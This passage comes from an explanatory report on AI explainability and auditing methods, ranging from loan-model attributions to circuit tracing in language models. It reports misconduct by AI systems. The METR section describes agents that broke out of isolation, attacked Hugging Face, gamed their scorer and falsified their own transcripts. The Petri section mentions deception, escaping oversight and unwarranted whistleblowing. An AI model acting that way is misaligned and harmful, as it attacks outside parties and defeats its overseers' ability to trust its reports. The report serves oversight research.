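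The paper uses a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades to show how much the choice of distance matters. For one student with an earlier grade average of 3.7 and an admission test score of 48, the network predicted a better-than-average result. With a plain squared distance, the counterfactual that made the prediction exactly average had a grade average of −1.6, which no student can have, and a test score of 45.9. With the scaled distance, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and the test score fell to 32.4.

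For the two black students in the same group of five, the scaled search changed their test scores and also changed their race to white. This is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. A search that left race unchanged would not be evidence that the predictions were independent of race, because a counterfactual reveals only some of the factors an output depends on.

The search only requires running the model, but access to gradients makes it much faster. An applicant can use only changes that are possible, but the auditor may learn more from a change that nobody would make. If the estimate falls sharply when she lowers the debt by a trivial amount, she has found the kind of unintended jump that EASA wants developers to rule out. The method treats input factors as independent, so it describes how the model would respond to an edited record, not how the applicant's other circumstances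 would change if the debt really went down.

### Tracing an output to training examples

None of these methods explains why the model came to treat late payments as it does. To find out, a developer can look for the past loans in the training data that most affected this estimate. ISO/IEC's specification on explainability lists examples, numbers, text and pictures as forms an explanation can take.

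The obvious method is to remove one past loan, retrain the model and see how far the 42% moves. Nobody can afford to do that for every loan in a large data set. *Influence functions*, a technique from statistics that Koh and Liang applied to machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), estimate the result without retraining:

change from removing loan z ≈ (1/N) × ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇loss(z)

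N is the number of training loans. The term ∇loss(z) describes how the model's error on loan z would respond to a small change in each weight, and ∇f(x) describes how the applicant's estimate would respond. If the same weights matter for both, the loan has a large influence. The matrix H describes how the average training error curves as the weights change, and adjusts for some weights being easier to move than others.

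The developer needs the weights, the training data and the exact training objective, which is more access than any other method here requires. With that access, she might find that the past loans that raised the 42% most all had late payments in the month when the bank's payment system was down. The model would then have learned part of its rule from the bank's errors, and correcting the applicant's record would not fix the model.

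The formula assumes that training ended at a point where no small change to the weights would reduce the error, which is often untrue of large neural networks. It also scores each example separately. If the data contain 500 nearly identical loans, removing any one of them has little effect because the other 499 provide nearly the same information, so each may get a low score even if the group is responsible for the estimate. The developer can check a suspected group by removing it and retraining once.

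### Text, images and large models

A photograph or a letter has no short list of input factors, so somebody has to choose how to divide it into parts. LIME removes words from text, and in images it greys out patches of similar neighbouring pixels. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) likewise describes Shapley values as a method that works for any machine learning model and scores a set of simplified features instead of the raw input. Explanations that use larger parts need less computation and are easier to read, but they can hide the features that matter. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no selection of patches can explain because the tone covers the whole image.

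Integrated gradients can score every pixel in an image. The usual baseline is a black picture, but Sarpong and Commey warn that black pixels may themselves be informative, and a dark object may then get too little credit. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use all-zero embeddings as the baseline, which works mathematically but doesn't correspond to any text a person could write.

Counterfactuals work poorly for images. Tiny, barely visible changes to many pixels can make a network give an image a completely different label. Such a change meets the definition of a counterfactual but explains nothing useful about the picture. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* concludes that researchers need a better way to describe what real images look like before they can rely on counterfactuals for images.

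The computation needed to explain a single output varies widely. In 2016, LIME took less than three seconds on a laptop to explain one output of a random forest with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 samples, but about ten minutes for an image network. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 input factors, so a Shapley estimate needs about 10,000 runs of the model to go through those factors in a single order, while integrated gradients need a few hundred runs at most.

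A large language model outputs a sequence of words, each with its own probability, so the auditor first has to choose what to explain. In the bank's employment-letter system, she might choose the probability that the model answers "eight months". If the provider's interface reveals probabilities, she can delete one sentence of the letter at a time and see how that probability changes. For a letter of 40 sentences, this takes 40 runs, whereas computing exact Shapley values would take about a trillion.

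Sampling makes the problem manageable. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2024) removes random parts of a language model's input text, records the probability of the model's original response and fits a weighted sum, much as LIME does. A few dozen runs were often enough to identify the passages the response depended on. Interactions are harder to identify, since two sentences may matter only in combination. *SPEX* (Kang and colleagues, 2025) handles inputs of around 1,000 parts by assuming that only a few interactions matter. On long inputs, it reconstructed the models' outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score each part separately. A bank could do this for a disputed letter but probably not for every letter it receives.

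A tempting shortcut is to read off a language model's *attention* weights, which control how much it draws on each earlier word. They are easy to extract if the developer has the model itself. But Sarpong and Commey report work showing that different attention patterns can produce nearly identical outputs, so a high attention weight is poor evidence that a word mattered. (Attribution among a model's internal features is a separate method, which a later section covers.)

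Researchers have also traced the outputs of large models to their training data, with mixed results. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues used approximations to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that a training text's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases appeared in the reverse of their order in the question and answer. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang and colleagues searched more than 160 billion tokens, or pieces of words, for texts that had influenced a model with 8 billion parameters. An ordinary keyword search was better than their method at finding texts that stated the relevant fact. The texts that most affected an answer may therefore not be the ones that support it, so an investigator should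 decide which kind she is looking for.

### Matching the method to the question

According to Paterakis and colleagues, decision-makers who receive a ranked list of variables also want to know how the prediction would change after a feasible intervention. The loan case shows that even Shapley values can give the wrong figure for that change. When only a few factors differ, the auditor should look at the full set of altered runs before any summary of them. For larger systems, she has to choose a method, record the settings that could change its result, and test separately whether the explanation matches what the model does.

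| Specialist's question | Method | Access needed | Choices to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much did each factor contribute to the 32-point difference? | Shapley values | Ability to run the model | Baseline, and how missing factors are filled in |
| Do debt and late payments reinforce each other? | Full set of altered runs, or interaction scores | Ability to run the model | Baseline, and percentage points or log-odds |
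| What would the estimate be if only the debt changed? | One rerun with the debt changed | Ability to run the model | Replacement value |
| Which factors matter for records close to this one? | LIME | Ability to run the model | Sampling, random seed and width of the neighbourhood |
| Which pixels or words moved a neural network's output? | Integrated gradients | Gradients, usually through the weights | Baseline, path and number of points |
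| What is the smallest change that would give a different result? | Counterfactual search | Ability to run the model; gradients help | Distance, target and permitted changes |
| Which past loans led the model to this estimate? | Influence functions, with retraining as a check | Weights, training data and training objective | Approximations, and single examples or groups |

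## Explaining behaviour across many inputs and long tasks

An auditor who has explained the 42% knows about only one applicant. She could repeat the work for a thousand applicants and average each factor's scores, but the averages would be hard to interpret because they depend on the mix of applicants as well as on the model. Compared with the reference applicant, high debt scores 6 points for someone who has always paid on time and 12 for someone who has paid late. The average score for high debt is therefore 9 if half of the high-debt applicants have paid late, but 6.6 if only a tenth have, even though the model is the same.

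Attributions also don't show whether the model's estimates are correct. The explanations for self-employed applicants could look ordinary even if every estimate for them was too low. And if the model fails only on a rare group, a sample of a thousand applicants may include nobody from that group.

The problem is worse for *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks by taking many actions. Each action may make sense given the one before it, but the whole series may still lead to a result nobody intended. Explaining behaviour therefore requires methods that start from many inputs, or from the full record of a task.

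### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

To see how the loan model generally responds to debt, the auditor can draw a *partial dependence* plot, a method from Friedman's *Greedy Function Approximation* (2001). She sets every applicant's debt to the same value v, leaves the rest of each record alone, runs the model and averages the results:

PD(v) = (1/N) × Σ f(v, rest of record i)

Here f is the model's estimate and N is the number of applicants. Repeating this for many values of v gives a curve.

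Partial dependence can mislead when input factors are correlated. Suppose half of the bank's applicants match the reference applicant, and the other half have high debt and late payments. The model estimates 10% for the first group and 40% for the second. At high debt, partial dependence averages the second group's 40% with the 16% that the model gives to someone with high debt and no late payments, which makes 28%. Nobody with that combination has ever applied. If the model returned an arbitrary 80% for it instead, the curve would show 60% at high debt, although no applicant's estimate had changed.

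*Accumulated local effects*, which Apley and Zhu introduced in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2020), avoid most of these invented people. The auditor divides debt into narrow bands. Within each band, she takes only the applicants whose debt really falls there, moves their debt from the bottom of the band to the top, and averages the change in the estimate. She then adds up the changes band by band:

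ALE(v) = Σ over bands up to v of the average of [f(top of band, rest of record i) − f(bottom of band, rest of record i)]

In this example, debt (D) and late payments (L) each run from 0 (the reference applicant) to 1 (the real applicant), and employment stays at the reference value. The loan formula from the previous section becomes 10 + 6D + 12L + 12 × D × L. Applicants are spread evenly along the scale, and their late payments rise exactly in step with their debt.

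| Debt band | Average late payments in the band | Rise in partial dependence | Rise in accumulated local effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.125 | 3.0 points | 1.9 points |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.375 | 3.0 points | 2.6 points |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.625 | 3.0 points | 3.4 points |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.875 | 3.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Total | | 12 points | 12 points |

Partial dependence gives a straight line, as if extra debt mattered equally for everyone. For the bank's actual applicants, extra debt matters more than twice as much in the highest band as in the lowest, because people with high debt have also paid late. Plotting the applicants' estimates against their debt would be no better, because the curve's 30-point rise would also include the effect of late payments.

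An accumulated local effects curve doesn't predict what would happen if one applicant's debt went from 0 to 1, because each band uses different people. Bands with few applicants also give noisy results. Both methods average over people who may respond differently. Poretschkin and colleagues list a remedy, *individual conditional expectation* plots, which draw a separate line for each applicant. Here the lines would rise by 6 to 18 points, with the 6-point rise for someone who has never paid late. These lines still pass through combinations that no applicant has, so the auditor should mark which parts rest on real records.

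### From one missed pedestrian to a systematic weakness

A curve can show exactly how the model's estimates change with debt without showing where those estimates are wrong. Specialists have to compare outputs with known outcomes to find the errors. ISO/IEC's draft specification accordingly lists error analysis among empirical methods, separately from post hoc methods.

The simplest search divides past borrowers into groups and compares predicted with actual defaults in each. Software can also find groups that nobody specified in advance, such as by training a small decision tree to predict where the model makes its largest errors. Each branch then describes a group in readable terms, such as self-employed applicants under a certain age. If a specialist tests 200 groups at the usual 5% significance level and the model has no real weakness, about 10 groups will look bad by chance. It is safer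 to search for groups in one half of the data and measure their error rates in the other.

The Fraunhofer catalogue shows how the work proceeds from a single error, in which a detector missed a person in a red sweater. If the detector's developers only added the image to the training data, they wouldn't know whether they had fixed anything.

Experts begin with a hypothesis they could prove wrong, such as that the detector misses people in red sweaters more often than other people. They then mark the part of an image in the catalogue that shows the person, and software searches the data for similar images. The result depends heavily on how the software measures similarity. It may return red cars, or people in any clothing who stand in the same pose, so somebody has to remove the images that don't fit. If the data contains very few red sweaters, the search can't settle the question, and the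 developers have to collect more images.

Next they measure the error rate and, to interpret it, compare it with the rate for a similar group. Suppose the detector misses 18 of 200 people in red sweaters and 6 of 200 similar people in other clothing. The rates are 9% and 3%, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 11 points. The developers should exclude the image that prompted the search, since they chose it because the detector got it wrong.

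Poretschkin and colleagues' example stops at analysing the detector's performance on the retrieved images. This analysis can show that the detector tends to miss people in red sweaters, but not that the sweaters cause the misses. Perhaps most of the red sweaters appear in pictures taken at dusk. To separate the two explanations, the developers can photograph the same people in the same places in red and in blue, or recolour the sweaters in existing images and run the detector on both versions. If it finds the people in blue and misses them in red, colour is the cause. Recoloured images are easier to produce, but the editing itself may affect the network's output, so a few real photographs are worth taking. If the detector misses both versions at dusk, the developers should start again with a hypothesis about light.

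The catalogue gives another case in which the explanation came first. A heat map showed that a classifier recognised ships mainly by the wave pattern, and the developers retrained it on images with more varied waves. A specialist would also want the classifier's error rate on ships in calm harbours before and after the retraining.

### Finding patterns in transcripts

A language model has no factor like debt to plot, and an agent's failure may take hours to develop. Specialists rely mainly on the *transcript*, the record of everything the model received, wrote and did. It often includes the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before acting. The steps are the same as in the red sweater example, but a person can read only a small fraction of the transcripts, so another language model usually does most of the searching and counting.

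Some tools search existing transcripts. Docent, which the research organisation Transluce released in 2025, lets a specialist describe a pattern in ordinary words and uses a language model to find and group the matching passages. Other tools produce new transcripts. In Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, a specialist writes a short description of a situation. An auditing model then plays the user and simulates any software the tested model can call, and a judge model scores the resulting conversation.

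Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 such descriptions and found cases of deception, attempts to escape oversight and help with harmful requests. In the most informative tests, on whistleblowing, some models given documents about misconduct at a fictional company tried to report it to outsiders. They sometimes did so even when the supposed misconduct was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. The researchers had to compare transcripts from versions of the story that differed only in the severity of the misconduct to learn that the models were probably responding more to the story's narrative pattern than to the harm.

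Anthropic's Bloom, released in December 2025, measures how often a model shows a given behaviour by generating many situations that might bring it out. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured itself less in comparisons with other models when it reasoned for longer. The transcripts showed that it was more often noticing the conflict of interest and declining to choose itself, whereas the score alone would suggest that it was judging more fairly.

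These scores are only as reliable as the judge model. Anthropic's researchers labelled 40 Bloom transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, reached a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75. These are good results, but even a correlation of 1 would only mean that the judge and the humans ranked the transcripts in the same order. A judge that always scored two points too high could still reach 1. With only 40 transcripts, the best judge's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from a little over 0.7 to a little over 0.9. Anthropic also developed Bloom, so anyone using it for a different behaviour would do well to label a sample of their own.

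Even an accurate judge gives mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain it, and the judge catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. It will flag 9 real cases and about 50 false ones. People then have to read everything it flags to find the real cases, plus a random sample of what it passed to check for cases it missed.

Another weakness of audits with invented situations is that a model may recognise the test and behave differently. A new version of Petri in January 2026 added a check for unrealistic scenarios. Such checks help, but transcripts of a system in real use are the surest evidence of what it does there.

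### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks in which each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tries to explain why in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI.

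METR had about 1,300 transcripts with unedited chains of thought. Most were extremely long, and many ran to millions of tokens. METR also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and it questioned nine OpenAI researchers. It concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

The investigators' first set of transcripts shows that a selected sample can be misleading. OpenAI had picked about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. To check how complete the set was, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. They could trace only 3 of the 15 messages about Hugging Face. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied almost 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule, including some from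 the first set. When the investigators repeated the check on the combined set, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action and linked 6 more to a particular agent or its script. They estimated that the combined set held slightly over 90% of the activity on the board.

#### What drove the agents

Nobody could read all this in six days, so GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the analysis. It went through the full set of transcripts twelve times, each time looking for a different kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. To study motives, it examined 100 agents that had joined the attack in the busiest hour and labelled the reasons in their chains of thought, allowing several per agent. It labelled 97 as wanting access to, or information about, the program that scored their work, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting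 to help other agents. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose understanding the scoring for about 60% and finding solutions or earlier records for about 30%.

The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into through the specified flaw. According to METR, agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and soon worked out the answers that would earn a pass. But they had read the paper and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts for cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could simply have submitted the answers. Instead they spent days trying to fool the check they expected, and attacked Hugging Face partly in the hope of learning how the check worked.

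The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The timing of the messages also supports the account. One leading agent mostly assigned others work on making cheats look legitimate, and it seems to have stopped pursuing Hugging Face when the attack turned up nothing useful for that purpose. This evidence matters because the motive labels rest entirely on written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced an action (the next section discusses this problem).

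#### How far to trust the findings

METR established the order of events much more reliably than the share of agents with each motive. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method on about 139,000 known ones. The median error was 12 seconds, although the worst was about nine hours. They had no time to inspect the motive labels in detail.

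The searches for particular behaviours returned false cases and missed real ones. A search for agents that considered warning a human returned 10 cases, of which only 3 to 6 were real, and none of those agents sent a warning. An early search for deception missed that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. A later one found this in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, but still missed at least one known case. A strict search found that at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while looser criteria gave about 50%, so such percentages are hard to interpret without the definition used.

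GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent disguised a harmful change with a harmless-sounding description, GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the incident were running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators on purpose, though they noticed no case of this. Adding a different model as a second reader, or having people read a random sample in full, would have reduced this risk.

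The loan auditor doesn't face the problem of falsified transcripts, because her model can't edit its own log. All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests. METR considers extensive hidden tampering unlikely, because it would have expected to find intermediate attempts, but it can't rule it out. It also found only rare, weak signs that agents wanted to hide from people, and warned that its searches could have missed a few stronger examples.

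Impossible tasks are a convincing reason for the cheating, but METR didn't test this explanation by changing the tasks. OpenAI had deactivated the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, so the investigators couldn't give it only solvable tasks and see whether it still cheated. They also had no natural comparison group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the transcripts covered only those that had used the message board. The evidence can show what those agents wrote about their reasons for joining in, but not what distinguished them from the agents that never did.

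The agreed scope excluded other questions, including whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier proposed that such investigations should also trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with the cause. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

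## Explaining language models from their internal computations and stated reasoning

METR's account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face is based on what the agents wrote. Specialists who have a model's weights can also study its *activations*, the lists of numbers that its layers calculate while it processes a text. Activations are better evidence than written reasoning in one respect, because they actually produced the output. But anyone can read the reasoning, whereas each activation consists of thousands of unlabelled numbers.

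Suppose the bank has switched its employment-letter system to its own copy of an openly published language model, so that its specialists can inspect and change the activations. The model recorded eight months of employment from an applicant's letter, and the applicant disputes that figure.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens and predicts one token at a time. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention layers move information from one token to another. The other layers, multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), process each token separately using *neurons*, units that each output a single number.

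*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes neurons as typically *polysemantic*, meaning that each takes part in many seemingly unrelated functions. A neuron therefore usually doesn't correspond to a single concept, such as probation periods or part-time work. Researchers think this happens partly because of *superposition*. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts.

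The problem can arise with just two neurons. Suppose a fixed-term contract produces the activations (1, 0), part-time work produces (0, 1) and a probation period produces (0.6, 0.8). A specialist who looks only at the first neuron can't tell probation from a weak sign of a fixed-term contract. Looking at both neurons helps, but (0.6, 0.8) could still mean either probation or a moderate sign of the other two together. This encoding works for the model as long as letters rarely mention several of these at once.

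### Probes

Specialists who already know which concept they want to find can train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. To find probation, they collect letters that do and don't mention it, run the model on them, record the residual stream h at one layer and fit

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where p is the estimated probability that the letter mentions probation. The fitted weights w also define a direction in the space of possible activations. The further an activation lies in that direction, the more confident the probe is. The specialists then measure the probe's accuracy on letters that it has not seen.

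An accuracy of 95% would show that the layer contains information about probation in a form that a weighted sum can extract. It would not show that the model uses the information, since the model could register the probation period and then ignore it when working out the length of employment. The probe may also have learned something else. If most of the probation letters came from one employer, it may have learned that employer's template, which a test on other employers' letters would reveal. (Probes can even score well on random networks, a control that the next section discusses.)

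### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* doesn't need a concept chosen in advance. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of many possible features, of which only a few are active at once. For an activation h, it calculates the feature strengths f and then a reconstruction ĥ:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the W and b terms to minimise

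‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first part penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. In the common version of the method, each feature's direction has length 1, which prevents training from reducing the penalty by shrinking the strengths and enlarging the directions.

Suppose the autoencoder has learned one feature for each of the three concepts above, λ is 0.2, and the activation is (0.6, 0.8). The table compares the best reconstruction from the probation feature with the best one from the other two.

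| Features used | Strengths | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Fixed-term and part-time | 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

The loss is lower with the probation feature because it replaces two other features. This reading is right for most letters if those two features rarely occur together. It would be wrong for a letter about a part-time, fixed-term job, and the specialist couldn't tell from the result. The probation feature also has a value of 0.9 instead of 1 because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small reconstruction error.

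A trained autoencoder's features don't come with names. Researchers name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, and they can easily get the name wrong. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) thought a feature was for any sum ending in 5, when it was for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. They discovered the mistake by running the model on every two-digit addition, but no one could check every possible employment letter this way.

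Features can also be narrower than the concept a specialist has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completed with the word "during". No single feature was active on all twelve. An auditor who switched off one "during" feature and saw no effect might wrongly conclude that the concept didn't matter.

### Attribution graphs

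A list of active features shows what a model represents at one layer but not how it got from the letter to "eight months". To trace those steps, Ameisen and colleagues use *transcoders*. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations, while a transcoder learns to imitate what an MLP layer does to its input. Researchers can therefore replace the MLP with the transcoder and follow the calculation through features instead of neurons.

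In the version called a *cross-layer transcoder*, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP and all later ones. If aᵏ stands for the feature strengths at layer k, the imitation of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷˡ = Σ over layers k up to ℓ of W_dec(k→ℓ) aᵏ

The training loss again has two parts:

Σ over layers of ‖ŷˡ − yˡ‖² + λ Σ over features of tanh(c × ‖W_dec,i‖ × aᵢ)

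Here yˡ is the real MLP output, ‖W_dec,i‖ is the norm of all of feature i's decoder weights, and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty is close to a count of the active features. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token on average.

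The researchers then build a *local replacement model* for one prompt. They swap in the transcoder, keep the original model's attention patterns fixed, and add *error nodes* to correct for the difference between the transcoder's output and the original output. The result matches the original model exactly, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) stresses that this is true only on that prompt.

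With attention fixed, each feature's effect on later features is a simple multiplication. The strength of the connection from feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the strength of s and w is the weight between them. If a feature for Texas has a strength of 3 and its weight to a feature for saying "Austin" is 0.5, it contributes 1.5. All such contributions add up to the target feature's input. The *attribution graph* is the network of these connections, from the words of the prompt to the predicted token.

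Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so software removes the least influential parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten, but the graph then explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and researchers group similar ones by hand, which takes a lot of labour and depends on their judgement. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate part of this grouping.

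### From a prompt to a tested mechanism

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly answered "Austin". The model might have worked this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a connection between Dallas and Austin from its training data.

The attribution graph contained groups of features for Dallas, Texas, capitals, saying the name of a capital, and saying "Austin". One path ran from Dallas through Texas to "Austin", and another path from the word "capital" joined it. A more direct path also ran from Dallas to "Austin", so the graph suggested that the model used both routes from Dallas.

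This was still a hypothesis about the replacement model. After settling on the labels and groups, the researchers tested it by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other states' capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

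In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the model's features for Texas with those for California. They found the California features by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain this result, because the prompt still contained "Dallas". The model must have been able to use the state as an intermediate step. Some other swaps needed much stronger activation, particularly when the substitute was not a US state.

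These interventions were fairly coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features, tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. They also kept the attention patterns fixed, so a change could not alter which tokens the model attended to. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their way of intervening guarantees some agreement between the graph and the effects on internal features, and they rely mostly on changes in the model's output. An auditor who repeats such a test should choose the strength and the layers in advance, and also suppress some unrelated features to check whether any large disturbance would have the same effect.

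The method can also show that a model has planned a word before writing it. Given the first line of a rhyming couplet ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the second line. When the researchers inserted a different planned word in 25 other poems, the model ended the line with that word in 70% of cases. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count this as planning only if the model represents the word before writing it and that representation affects what it writes. Showing that effect requires an intervention, because a probe could establish only that the representation is present.

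### How much circuit tracing leaves unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and they call these cases a biased sample. They say that even in these cases they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. At that rate, if the bank's specialists traced 40 disputed letters, they might get useful accounts of 10. They would probably get fewer, because the letters are much longer than "the capital of the state containing Dallas" and longer prompts make larger graphs.

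The transcoder is an imperfect copy of the model's MLPs. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs in their small 18-layer research model with transcoder features, it predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with a confidence of 80% or more, so the rate on ordinary text could be higher. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Error nodes fill these gaps in the graph, but nobody can interpret them. For one harmful request with garbled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

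Attention causes a different kind of failure. When the model correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it answered "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option. The graph didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, which was the step that most needed explaining. The graphs also leave out inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default until features for familiar names suppress them. To explain an invented answer, a specialist needs to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but a graph of active features won't include them unless she adds them.

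A replacement model can also produce the right output through the wrong computations. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both the replacement and the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so short stretches of a graph are more reliable than long chains.

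All this limits what an auditor can conclude from finding nothing. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation, and that finding no problems should only modestly reduce suspicion that a model is dangerous. A positive finding that holds up when tested with interventions is much stronger evidence.

The technique has spread beyond its inventors. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained person can often spot the key mechanism in a successful graph within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, not counting follow-up tests. That would be a reasonable amount of time to spend on an important dispute, provided somebody has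 already trained a transcoder for the bank's model.

### Turning activations into words

Reading features takes time, so researchers have looked for ways to translate activations directly into language. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), introduced the *Jacobian lens*, which lists the words that an activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ they calculate

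J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Each derivative measures how a small change in the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t would change the final layer at the same or a later token t′. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. The lens then multiplies an activation by J_ℓ and applies the model's last step to score every token in the vocabulary.

An activation might lead to a word in one text by accident. Because of the averaging, a word scores highly only if the activation would tend to produce it across many contexts. An older method, the *logit lens*, skips J_ℓ and applies the model's last step directly to an earlier layer. Its results are unreadable in many early layers because the model represents information differently there.

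In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It only counted to five, but as it did, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". In other examples, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code or had identified suspicious search results as an attempt to manipulate it. In a model that the researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

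Gurnee and colleagues call the part of the activations that the lens can describe the *J-space*, and they changed it to find out what it does. When they suppressed it, models could still write fluently and parse their input, but did worse at more complex reasoning. Models can also use its contents flexibly. In an example from Anthropic's summary, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can retrieve the country's capital, currency or continent. The J-space therefore contributes to the model's reasoning and is not just a by-product of producing text. The paper compares it to theories of conscious access in the human brain, but takes no position on whether models have experiences.

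In another experiment, researchers trained a model to state certain ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Removing the related words from the J-space largely undid the improvement.

The lens is quick to use, and its output is words, so an auditor doesn't have to invent labels. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so the bank could try it on its own. But the basic version covers only single-token concepts, so "fixed-term contract" might appear only as fragments or related words. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Most of the model's processing lies outside the J-space, and a word's absence from the list is poor evidence that the concept played no part.

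Other methods train a language model to describe an activation in full sentences. These descriptions are easier to read than a ranked list, but also easier to believe when they are wrong. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an opinion piece, objects that the describing model can hallucinate the thoughts it is supposed to report, and that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to which part of the description. A fluent sentence about the employment letter may come from what the describing model has learned about such letters in general. The auditor should treat the description as a lead and test it, for example by changing the activation and checking whether the answer changes.

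### Training models to be readable

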